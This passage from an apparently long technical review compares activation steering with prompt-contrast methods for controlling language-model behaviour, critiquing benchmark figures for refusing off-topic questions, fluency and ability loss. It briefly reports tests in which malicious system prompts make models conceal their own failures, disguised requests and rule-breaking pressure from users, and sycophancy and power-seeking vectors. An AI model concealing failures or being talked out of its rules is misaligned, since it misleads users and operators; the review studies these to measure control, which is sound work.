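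Panickssery and colleagues used 50 held-out questions for each behaviour, which would be far too few to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between the methods. If each method is tested on its own 50 prompts, the standard error of the difference is also about 10 points.

Sampling more replies to each prompt helps only a little if the prompts differ a lot. Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests used ten replies to each of 20 questions, so the 200 replies still cover only 20 questions. A bootstrap can account for this by redrawing the questions at random many times, keeping all the results for each question together, and recording how much the difference varies. *How Far Can You Steer?* redraws its test items 10,000 times this way, keeping the steered and unsteered results for each item paired.

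### Why the prompt baseline matters

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering methods could make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For the prompt baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

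For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions determined the best strength, and the other five supplied the score. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

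Averaged over the four test sets, prompting scored 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, scored 0.615. ReFT-r1, a vector trained on the examples, scored 0.543, and the average difference scored 0.239. The steering methods were tuned more than the prompt, which had no strength to adjust, but they still scored lower.

The average difference steered badly even though it was good at recognising the concepts. It gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted judge did. A linear classifier recognised concepts equally well, but its direction scored only 0.098 at steering. A developer therefore can't choose a steering vector by classification accuracy alone.

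AxBench may be somewhat unfair to the average difference because its positive and negative examples aren't matched contrast pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote the negative ones in response to a separately drawn set of instructions, so the vector presumably picked up differences in topic and writing style.

Xenos and colleagues' method tries to remove such differences by keeping only the directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. In their version of the test, which used 50 concepts and a different judge, this raised the score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.48 for the average difference to 0.84. The unsteered model scored 0.17 and the prompted one 1.03. Compared only with the unsteered model, even the average difference looks successful because it scores nearly three times as high, but it scores less than half as high as prompting.

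Some newer methods do beat AxBench's prompt. The table combines results from Wu and colleagues with later ones that Heyman and Vandeputte collected or produced, all for concepts from layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
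| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer replacement | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS trains the vector on preferences between answers. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce an intervention from the user's prompt and a steering instruction. These are the two methods that beat the prompt, and both need training, so their results don't show that a simple average of contrast pairs can beat it.

Tuning can change these scores as much as a new method can. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B after trying four learning rates, compared with 0.641 in the original layer-20 results, though other training details may also have differed. *From Input to Output* (2026) found that a way of selecting steering directions that had worked on the 9B model with one judge and procedure brought no gain on the 2B model with AxBench's judge and procedure. It concludes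 that absolute scores are sensitive to such details, so small differences between papers mean little.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to study how the network represents concepts. But for someone choosing a way to control a product, this training is a real advantage of prompting, and a fair test should count it. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), by one of AxBench's lead authors, advises always starting with a prompt baseline.

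AxBench didn't test output contrast, so it can't settle the choice between that and activation steering. It also rewards a model for mentioning something, whereas CareCompanion has to withhold an answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* adds that many of AxBench's concepts are very narrow and that its instructions were sampled without regard to the concept. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

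### An early comparison on toxic text

Turner and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They had OPT-6.7B continue 1,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that often lead models to write toxic text. They used an automatic service to score the toxicity of each continuation and a GPT-3 model to measure its perplexity, which they call disfluency.

Activation Addition, using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, had a toxicity of 0.112 and a perplexity of 13.8. The better version of PREADD, which chooses its unwanted prefix for each request, had a toxicity of 0.122 and a perplexity of 56.6. On these figures, Activation Addition is slightly less toxic and far more fluent.

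But Turner and colleagues didn't run PREADD. They copied its figures, and those for the prompted model, from Pei and colleagues' paper, and set them beside an unsteered model that they had run themselves. Pei and colleagues' own unsteered model had a very different score:

| Run by | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| Turner and colleagues | Activation Addition | 0.112 | 13.8 |
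| Pei and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.152 | 49.9 |
| Pei and colleagues | Prompt against toxicity | 0.200 | 54.3 |
| Pei and colleagues | PREADD, fixed prefix | 0.134 | 51.7 |
| Pei and colleagues | PREADD, chosen prefix | 0.122 | 56.6 |

Most of the gap between PREADD and Activation Addition comes from the set-up, because the same unsteered model had a perplexity of 49.9 in one paper and 8.9 in the other.

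Sampling is probably the main cause. Turner and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 30% of the total probability, which makes text very predictable, while Pei and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary. In Pei and colleagues' table, a method that sampled from only the 100 most probable tokens had a low perplexity of 22.1, which they attribute to the sampling. The two papers also used different versions of GPT-3 to measure perplexity. Turner and colleagues disclose both differences in their reproducibility statement, but the results appear side by side in the table.

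If we compare each method with its own baseline, which one raised perplexity more depends on the calculation. Activation Addition had the larger percentage increase (55%, against 13% for PREADD), but PREADD had the larger absolute increase (6.7 points, against 4.9). Neither calculation fully corrects for the sampling. The fluency gap in the published table can't be trusted, and the data don't show which method damages the text less.

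The toxicity result is also weak evidence. Activation Addition reduced toxicity by 16% and PREADD by 20%, each from its own baseline. Turner and colleagues report that Activation Addition's advantage is statistically significant, but their test ignores the sampling error in PREADD's score of 0.122. The two methods also used unrelated contrast pairs, one about love and hate and the other about toxic text.

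The same problem affects Turner and colleagues' test of turning negative film reviews positive and vice versa. They describe PREADD's fluency as seven times worse, which is true only relative to their own unsteered model. PREADD raised perplexity by about a third over Pei and colleagues' baseline, while Activation Addition more than doubled it over Turner and colleagues' baseline. PREADD also changed the sentiment more often in both directions, succeeding 62–63% of the time, compared with 43–56% for Activation Addition on the same model. These success rates also have different baselines. Without steering, negative reviews turned positive 44.5% of the time in Turner and colleagues' runs and 14.1% in Pei and colleagues'.

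Each method reduced toxicity compared with its own unsteered baseline, but ranking them would require running both on the same passages, with the same sampling settings and the same scoring model. A 2026 comparison of defences against adversarial prompts used more closely matched conditions.

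## How reliably the behaviour changes

A method can raise the average behaviour score and still fail on many individual prompts. Making CareCompanion refuse more often helps little if the extra refusals are to questions about medicines, or if it still answers disguised off-topic questions.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Steering vectors often fail on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector that worked on average could have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others, as Braun (2025) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They also found that some behaviours didn't respond to steering at all, and that vectors worked less well on prompts unlike the ones used to create them.

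To find out why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others, Braun built Contrastive Activation Addition vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun also tried seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so rewording the pairs may not help with a behaviour that is hard to steer. Braun thinks steering is unreliable for some behaviours because a single direction is too simple to represent them.

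Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They built vectors from half of each dataset and measured the steerability slope on the other half, using the gap between the logits of the wanted and unwanted answers. The best predictor of the slope was a signal-to-noise ratio:

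$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator adds up how much the activations vary within the positive side and within the negative side. A high ratio means the two sides are far apart compared with the spread within each.

Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, and the same when they did this for layers. A developer can compute the ratio from already recorded activations before trying any steering.

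Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The irrelevant features in these data varied at random, but real contrast pairs can contain an irrelevant difference that is the same in every pair.

Such a difference can raise the score while making the vector worse. In the earlier example, the pairs had differences of $(2,-1)$, $(4,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, where the second coordinate was irrelevant. Their average cosine similarity with the steering vector, the measure of agreement that Braun used, is 0.81. If the irrelevant difference were −10 in every pair, this figure would rise to 0.99 and the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio would rise from 5 to 104, but the vector would consist almost entirely of the irrelevant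 feature. A high score therefore doesn't show that the vector represents the right thing, though a low score is still a good reason to rewrite the pairs or choose another method.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Even successful steering doesn't reveal how the network represents a behaviour, according to Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their argument uses the matrix $J_t$, which records how strongly each logit responds to a small change in the activation. Suppose that the logits don't respond at all to some direction $u$, so that $J_t u = 0$. Then

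$$J_t(v+u) = J_t v + J_t u = J_t v$$

For small changes, $v$ plus any multiple of $u$ has the same effect on the logits as $v$ alone. Infinitely many vectors therefore steer equally well, and testing the model's outputs cannot distinguish them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. When they added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector, the trait scores given by automatic classifiers changed on average by only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared the average difference in activations with a direction found by principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two were about 123 degrees apart, but the scores of the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

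The experiments are weaker than the mathematical argument. The random vectors changed the network's outputs, even though the classifiers didn't register much change in the trait. When Venkatesh and Kurapath measured logits instead of traits, adding a random vector to Qwen's steering vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector itself had. The scores also compare two steered texts with each other, so two vectors that both fail to change the trait would count as equivalent.

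In one test, the gap reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, above the limit of 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath set. They attribute this to high variance in the classifiers' scores. That explanation is doubtful, because higher variance makes a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.

Small random errors in a vector may do little harm to the behaviour, which is reassuring for a developer. The danger is that a vector may pass the test for the wrong reason.

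### Steering towards a meaning or a letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* examines how steering can appear to work for a wrong reason that is easy to miss in multiple-choice tests. The researchers built vectors from NormBank, a collection of situations in which a given behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Option A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected" during this process, so a vector meant to steer from "taboo" to "expected" might push the model towards the meaning "expected" or just towards the letter C.

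To tell these apart, the researchers kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. The table gives the average shift in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each figure is a change in the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, minus the change that random vectors caused:

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
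|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors looked very effective with the original letters, but with the last letter assignment they pushed the models away from the intended meaning. A component that made up 15.4% of each vector's squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect.

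The problem depends on the layer. The results in the table come from layers about three-quarters of the way through each network, which is later than most steering methods intervene. When the researchers added vectors of the same length halfway through, the intended meaning had slightly more effect than the letter. Vectors added at middle layers also followed the meaning under all five reassignments on a second dataset, Social Chemistry 101. Its pairs were less closely matched, so the layer may not be the only cause. Results also differed between models. In Qwen, the meaning had more effect than the letter in a larger test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols.

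Recording the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, removed 98% of the letter effect. Balancing the letters across the contrast pairs should also reduce it.

The researchers also tested published vectors for Llama 2 on written answers, using three language models as judges. The judges' scores agreed closely with human ratings of 180 answers. The refusal vector had raised the multiple-choice score considerably, but it didn't increase refusals in the written answers, where the average change was −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector made the written answers more sycophantic, although it had slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. A developer who wants CareCompanion to decline questions should therefore choose the vector by its effect on written refusals.

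### Removing what other concepts share

The method that Xenos and colleagues propose, Contrastive Covariance Steering, tries to clean the vector without knowing in advance what has contaminated it. It needs examples of several concepts, not just the target. The software first finds the average activation for each concept, then the average of those averages, $\mu_G$. For the target concept $t$, it computes

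$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}S_c$$

Here $S_c$ measures how far, and in which directions, the activations for concept $c$ spread around $\mu_G$. $N$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise their spread. The software keeps the $k$ directions in which the target's spread most exceeds the penalised spread of the others, and removes all other directions from the difference between the target's average and $\mu_G$. If several concepts vary in length, for example, the direction for length should mostly disappear from the vector.

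In the test where about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the simple average lost 46% of its score, while the cleaned vector lost 12%. The simple average had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, compared with 0.07 for the cleaned vector. The cleaned vector scored 0.543, and a version that used the topic labels to remove the topic direction explicitly scored 0.583.

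The method doesn't need many other concepts. Most of the improvement on AxBench came from the first 5 to 10, and the score fell when Xenos and colleagues increased the number from 20 to 50. Tuning $k$ and $r$ isn't essential either. With the same values everywhere, the method beat the other steering methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For CareCompanion, the other concepts might include medical advice, apologies and short answers. But an apology is also part of a refusal, so removing it could weaken the vector.

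Xenos and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B through conversations of 20 turns. They used five AxBench concepts and 30 conversations for each method. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the concept, were reasonably fluent, or both, averaged over the first three and last three turns:

| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
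| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Average difference | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |

The system prompt gradually lost its influence but never damaged the text. Neither steering vector lost influence, but both made the text less and less fluent, and the average-difference vector eventually produced repetition loops.

The final lead of 9 points over the system prompt is uncertain. If replies within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points with 30 conversations. The system prompt was only a short instruction to incorporate the concept, and a developer could repeat it during the conversation. The comparison doesn't include the vector and the system prompt together, which is how CareCompanion would use them.

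### Refusing off-topic questions with output contrast

Researchers have tried both kinds of intervention on models that answer from memory rather than from a supplied document. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cites ContextFocus, which steers activations to keep answers faithful to the document. CAD contrasts outputs for the same purpose. Dong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on output contrast for system prompts.

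They tested five models on Lei and colleagues' 21 assistants, with 50 permitted and 50 off-topic questions for each. The software always took the highest-scoring token. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of permitted questions accepted, plain off-topic questions refused and disguised off-topic questions refused, in that order:

| Model | System prompt alone | Default negative prompt, $\alpha=1$ | Over-helpful negative prompt, $\alpha=3$ |
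|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 / 18 / 1 | 73 / 61 / 15 | 96 / 63 / 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53 / 66 / 35 | 36 / 76 / 44 | 78 / 53 / 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89 / 33 / 45 | 84 / 46 / 57 | 94 / 50 / 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90 / 52 / 18 | 80 / 61 / 37 | 94 / 67 / 15 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80 / 50 / 14 | 66 / 76 / 22 | 94 / 55 / 13 |

With the default negative prompt, every model refused more off-topic questions but also accepted fewer permitted ones. These results contradict Dong and colleagues' own claim that acceptance stays stable or increases. Raising the strength to 2 worsened this trade-off. Llama then refused 81% of plain off-topic questions but accepted only 44% of permitted ones, which would make CareCompanion useless to most patients.

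The over-helpful negative prompt gave a much better balance on plain questions. At a strength of 3, Llama refused slightly more of them than with the default prompt at a strength of 1, and it still accepted 96% of permitted questions. But it refused only 5% of disguised questions. Lei and colleagues' combined score averages the two refusal rates and was 50 for both settings, so it does not show this difference.

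In the other four models, the over-helpful prompt reduced refusals of disguised questions. Qwen-2.5-7B also refused fewer plain questions. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe the prompt's benefit as particularly clear on adversarial questions.

This may happen because the contrast strengthens a distinction the model already makes between questions that seem to fit its role and questions that don't. A disguised question seems to fit, so the contrast would make the model more willing to answer it. The acceptance rates are consistent with this explanation. The four models that refused fewer disguised questions all accepted more permitted ones, while Llama refused more disguised questions and accepted fewer permitted ones. If the explanation is right, increasing the strength won't fix the problem. The pair of prompts would have to include disguised requests and state that the assistant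 should refuse them.

A better-worded prompt is the obvious alternative, such as the reminder that worked so well for Llama-3.3-70B in Lei and colleagues' tests, but Dong and colleagues didn't test one on these questions.

### Format rules, personas and reading level

Output contrast brought smaller improvements when the instruction didn't conflict with the model's training. IFEval is a set of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. Dong and colleagues moved these constraints into the system prompt and contrasted it with a default one. At a strength of 1, strict accuracy rose in all five models:

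| Model | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

The average gain at a strength of 1 is 3.1 points, not the 5.2 that Dong and colleagues state. Llama accounts for more than half of the total gain. The two models with the lowest initial accuracy gained only about a point each, although Dong and colleagues say that such models benefited most. At a strength of 2, every model except Llama did worse than with the system prompt alone.

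These gains depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Dong and colleagues wrote the constraints in five ways for Qwen-2.5-7B. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points, much wider than the range of 5.4 to 7.2 given in the text. Accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without contrast and from 65.0% to 68.6% with a contrast strength of 1, so contrast roughly halved the gap between the best and worst wordings.

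Contrast also changed which wording was best. The wording with the lowest accuracy on its own had the highest with contrast, and the one with the highest accuracy on its own came last. A developer who chooses the wording first and adds contrast afterwards could therefore miss the best combination. The main IFEval test used the wording that gained least, so contrast may help this model more than that test shows.

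Dong and colleagues added persona statements to the system prompt and measured how far the model's answers to profile questions shifted. With one statement, a contrast strength of 2 raised the score by 0.07 to 0.13 in every model. They suggest that one statement with contrast can therefore replace several, but five statements without contrast scored higher than one with it in all five models. The size of the effect is unclear for Qwen-2.5-7B, which gained 0.13 in the main results but 0.05 in the detailed breakdown.

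The largest changes came from asking a model to act like a student who is bad at mathematics. With the prompt alone, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems. Contrast reduced this to 31.5% at a strength of 1 and 11% at a strength of 2. The drop could be this large because the prompt alone had little effect. Contrast also reduced accuracy somewhat when the prompt described a strong student.

Steering can reduce the average error in reading level yet leave some text too difficult and make other text too easy. Dong and colleagues asked the models to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and compared the difficulty of the text with a target school grade. For Qwen-2.5-14B, a strength of 2 cut the average error from 3.4 grades to 1.8. But the six-year-old's text was still at about grade 6, against a target of 2. With one version of the 18-year-old prompt, the text went from 2.4 grades too difficult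 to 2.9 grades too easy. The contrast seems to have made the writing simpler regardless of the persona.

### When training has already strengthened the system prompt

Mu and colleagues tested classifier-free guidance on a wider range of system prompts, many of them based on real products. Their tests included 239 handwritten requests that either fit or conflict with the assistant's rules. Another 504 cases used examples of unrelated tasks to try to distract the model. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B as released and on a version they had trained further to follow system prompts, using pairs of better and worse answers.

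The table gives the percentage of cases passed without guidance and with a guidance weight of 1.5, which equals a strength of 0.5:

| Test | Released, $\alpha=0$ | Released, $\alpha=0.5$ | Trained, $\alpha=0$ | Trained, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| IFEval rules in the system prompt | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
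| Protecting an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Rules of games and security tasks | 62.3 | 61.8 | 85.3 | 84.7 |

Guidance helped the released model most with distracting examples and format rules. These are the only improvements in the table where the 95% confidence intervals with and without guidance don't overlap. Guidance had almost no effect on the last test, in which users try to talk the model into breaking its rules. Mu and colleagues also tried a narrower negative prompt without the rules, which gave 63.5%, still close to the baseline. Their statement that guidance improved the released model on all benchmarks is therefore too strong.

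Guidance at this strength raised the trained model's scores by about a point at most. Even without guidance, the trained model did better on every test than the released model did with it. Training can evidently give a system prompt more influence than guidance can add. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance strengthens mechanisms the model already has. That would explain why guidance helped with distractions, where the model needs to keep following an instruction, but did little when a user directly challenged the rules.

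### Improvements that don't come from the contrast

Models that read images sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. The usual output-contrast methods for reducing these errors compare the model's outputs for the original input with its outputs for a degraded one, such as a blurred image, and amplify the difference. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that these methods don't reduce the errors.

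Many of the methods also use a plausibility cut-off, which makes sampling less random. When the researchers applied the cut-off alone, sampled answers improved about as much as with the full contrast methods, and on several other benchmarks it gave the largest gains. The cut-off adds no information about the image, so it can't have corrected how the model processes the image. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reaches the same conclusion for free-form answers and attributes the whole improvement to the cut-off.

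Yes-or-no questions have a different problem. Much of the apparent gain came from moving all the answers in one direction, according to the critique as summarised in *Lost in Contrast* (2026). Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether an object is in a picture, and the right answer is "yes" for 50 of them. It wrongly says "no" 20 times and wrongly says "yes" 5 times, so its accuracy is 75%. A contrast that makes "yes" more likely on every question might correct 10 of the wrong "no" answers and add 3 wrong "yes" answers. Accuracy would rise to 82%, even though the model now reports 8 objects that aren't there instead of 5. *CONCOR* warns that tests can count such a shift towards "yes" as a reduction in errors.

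The cut-off can't explain Dong and colleagues' results, because their formula doesn't include one and they took the highest-scoring token both with and without contrast. Mu and colleagues kept their cut-off at 0.1 while they varied the guidance strength. The released model's score on distracting examples rose from 68.5% at a strength of 0.1 to 78.2% at 0.5, and a fixed cut-off can't by itself explain that increase.

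A general shift towards refusing or answering is a more serious concern for the off-topic tests. With the default negative prompt, all five models refused more questions of every kind, much as they would if the contrast simply made refusal more likely. With the over-helpful prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B accepted more permitted questions and refused more undisguised off-topic ones. A general shift couldn't have produced both changes, so the contrast did help these three models distinguish between the two kinds of question.

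## What control costs in fluency and ability

A steered CareCompanion still has to explain prescriptions in clear sentences and get simple sums right. Both methods can damage these abilities as steering strength increases, though in different ways, and some common tests don't detect the damage.

### Loops and broken-off replies

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, sorts the failures of steered text into repetition collapse, where the model repeats itself, and truncation collapse, where the reply breaks off. The researchers steered seven behaviours and found that the text collapsed abruptly under some conditions. The risk of collapse depended on the behaviour and the direction of steering, so steering strength alone doesn't predict when the text will fail.

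Softmax may explain the abruptness. A reply ends when the model samples a special end token. Suppose this token has a 0.01% chance at each position in the middle of a reply. A 500-token reply then has a 5% chance of stopping early. If a steering vector raises the end token's logit by 3, its chance grows about 20-fold, and 63% of such replies stop early. If doubling the strength raises the logit by 6, a typical reply ends after about 25 tokens.

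A constant steering vector can start repetitive loops because it tends to favour the same words at every step. Once a word appears, the model may also be more likely to predict it again. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists this feedback among several proposed causes of repetition, along with repetitive training text.

Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the behavioural effect. This should work well for refusals, because CareCompanion rarely needs more steering once it has started to apologise. But the vector then can't correct a reply that goes wrong later.

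Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries and found that high steering strengths consistently led to repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone preserved the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control. Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control.

More rarely, a steered model interrupts itself. When McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off the topic of its task, it wrote a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic in 3.8% of cases, while the steering continued.

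### Activations outside their usual range

The later layers of a network learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that these activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface within a much larger space. A steering vector moves them in a straight line, so a large enough step takes them off the surface, where the later layers process them less reliably.

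Simple geometry accounts for part of the damage. Let $\eta$ be the length of the added vector $\alpha v$ divided by the length of the activation. Later layers normalise the activation to a standard length before processing it. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the original content shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}$$

The original activation shrinks to 89% of its length at $\eta = 0.5$, 71% at 1 and 32% at 3. Everything the network had computed about a patient's question would shrink by the same proportion. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering vectors often need to be at least as long as the activation, so the loss can be substantial at useful strengths.

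Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the original length after steering as one of its safeguards for fluency. In its tests, as steering strength rose, the behavioural effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply.

However, restoring an activation's exact original length isn't always best. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised concepts from an activation's direction about as well as from the whole activation, but did little better than chance from its length alone. Aparin and Gaintseva then turned the activations to a fixed angle towards the concept and varied only their length. At the strongest setting, making them 20% longer than the originals always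 gave the lowest perplexity. Modest increases in length cut perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. This may be because the later layers' additions are smaller relative to a longer activation and so disturb it less.

Other repairs are designed to keep activations within their usual range. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a second model on ordinary activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards that range. This improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent in an 8B Llama model. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength according to how far each input lies within the usual distribution.

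The loss of ability also depends on the quality of the vector. Hao and colleagues steered at a strength of 2 and measured the change in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Vectors built from a single pair lowered the score by 31% in Llama 3 8B and by 60% in the 70B model. With 89 pairs, the 8B model scored 4% above its baseline and the 70B model 8% below. A vector averaged over more pairs contains less noise, so it presumably disturbs fewer unrelated abilities.

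Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, because the 70B model's written answers lost coherence more slowly. The MMLU figures suggest the opposite. Neither comparison is conclusive, since the same steering strength can be a larger intervention in one model than in another.

### Uniform and selective steering

If steering harms ordinary activations, steering only the tokens that need it should do less harm. Herbster and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using malicious system prompts to instruct the models either to conceal a failure they were responsible for or to be dismissive towards a distressed user. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion with uniform steering and with their two token-level methods.

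Each cell in the table gives a judge's score for the trait, followed by its score for coherence, both out of 100:

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Uniform steering | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
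| Moved to target | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Mirrored | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods restored most of the lost compassion. Honesty recovered less, especially with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues got these results by steering the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. When they steered only the reply, Llama's honesty score under uniform steering fell from 75 to 38, probably because the malicious instructions then reached the later layers unaltered.

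The coherence scores suggest that the methods are about equally harmless, but the ability tests separate them. Without steering, Llama scored 82.2 on MMLU:

| Llama's MMLU score | Honesty vector | Compassion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | about 69 | about 75 |
| Moved to target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirrored | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Two other tests used written answers. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10 on 80 questions, and in AlpacaEval a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary instructions. On Llama, uniform steering did worse than no steering on both tests, while the mirror method stayed close to the baseline. On Qwen, both token-level methods stayed close to the baseline on all three tests, and within about 2.5 points of it on MMLU.

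Herbster and colleagues say that uniform steering damages ability most, but the target method lost more MMLU points with Llama's honesty vector. They explain that ordinary benchmark text lies near or below that vector's honesty threshold, so the software steers it as if it were dishonest. Such mistakes do a lot of damage at the chosen strength, because the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example. The mirror method hardly moves tokens just below the threshold.

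The mirror method may preserve ability partly because it steers less. Its honesty scores were 13 points below uniform steering's on Llama and 26 points below on Qwen. The compassion results on Qwen are better evidence for the method, because it restored more compassion than uniform steering did and lowered MMLU scores less.

Uniform steering caused more repetition in long conversations. In ten-turn conversations with Llama steered toward compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, but stayed stable with the mirror method. In single replies, uniform compassion steering at strengths of 4 and above raised the average length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many replies would probably have been longer without it.

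### Losing track of the prompt

A steered model can write well-formed sentences and still miss information in its prompt. In an example from *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), a model steered towards power-seeking responded to a maths problem about a pizza by saying that the pizza's cost was not provided, although the problem stated it.

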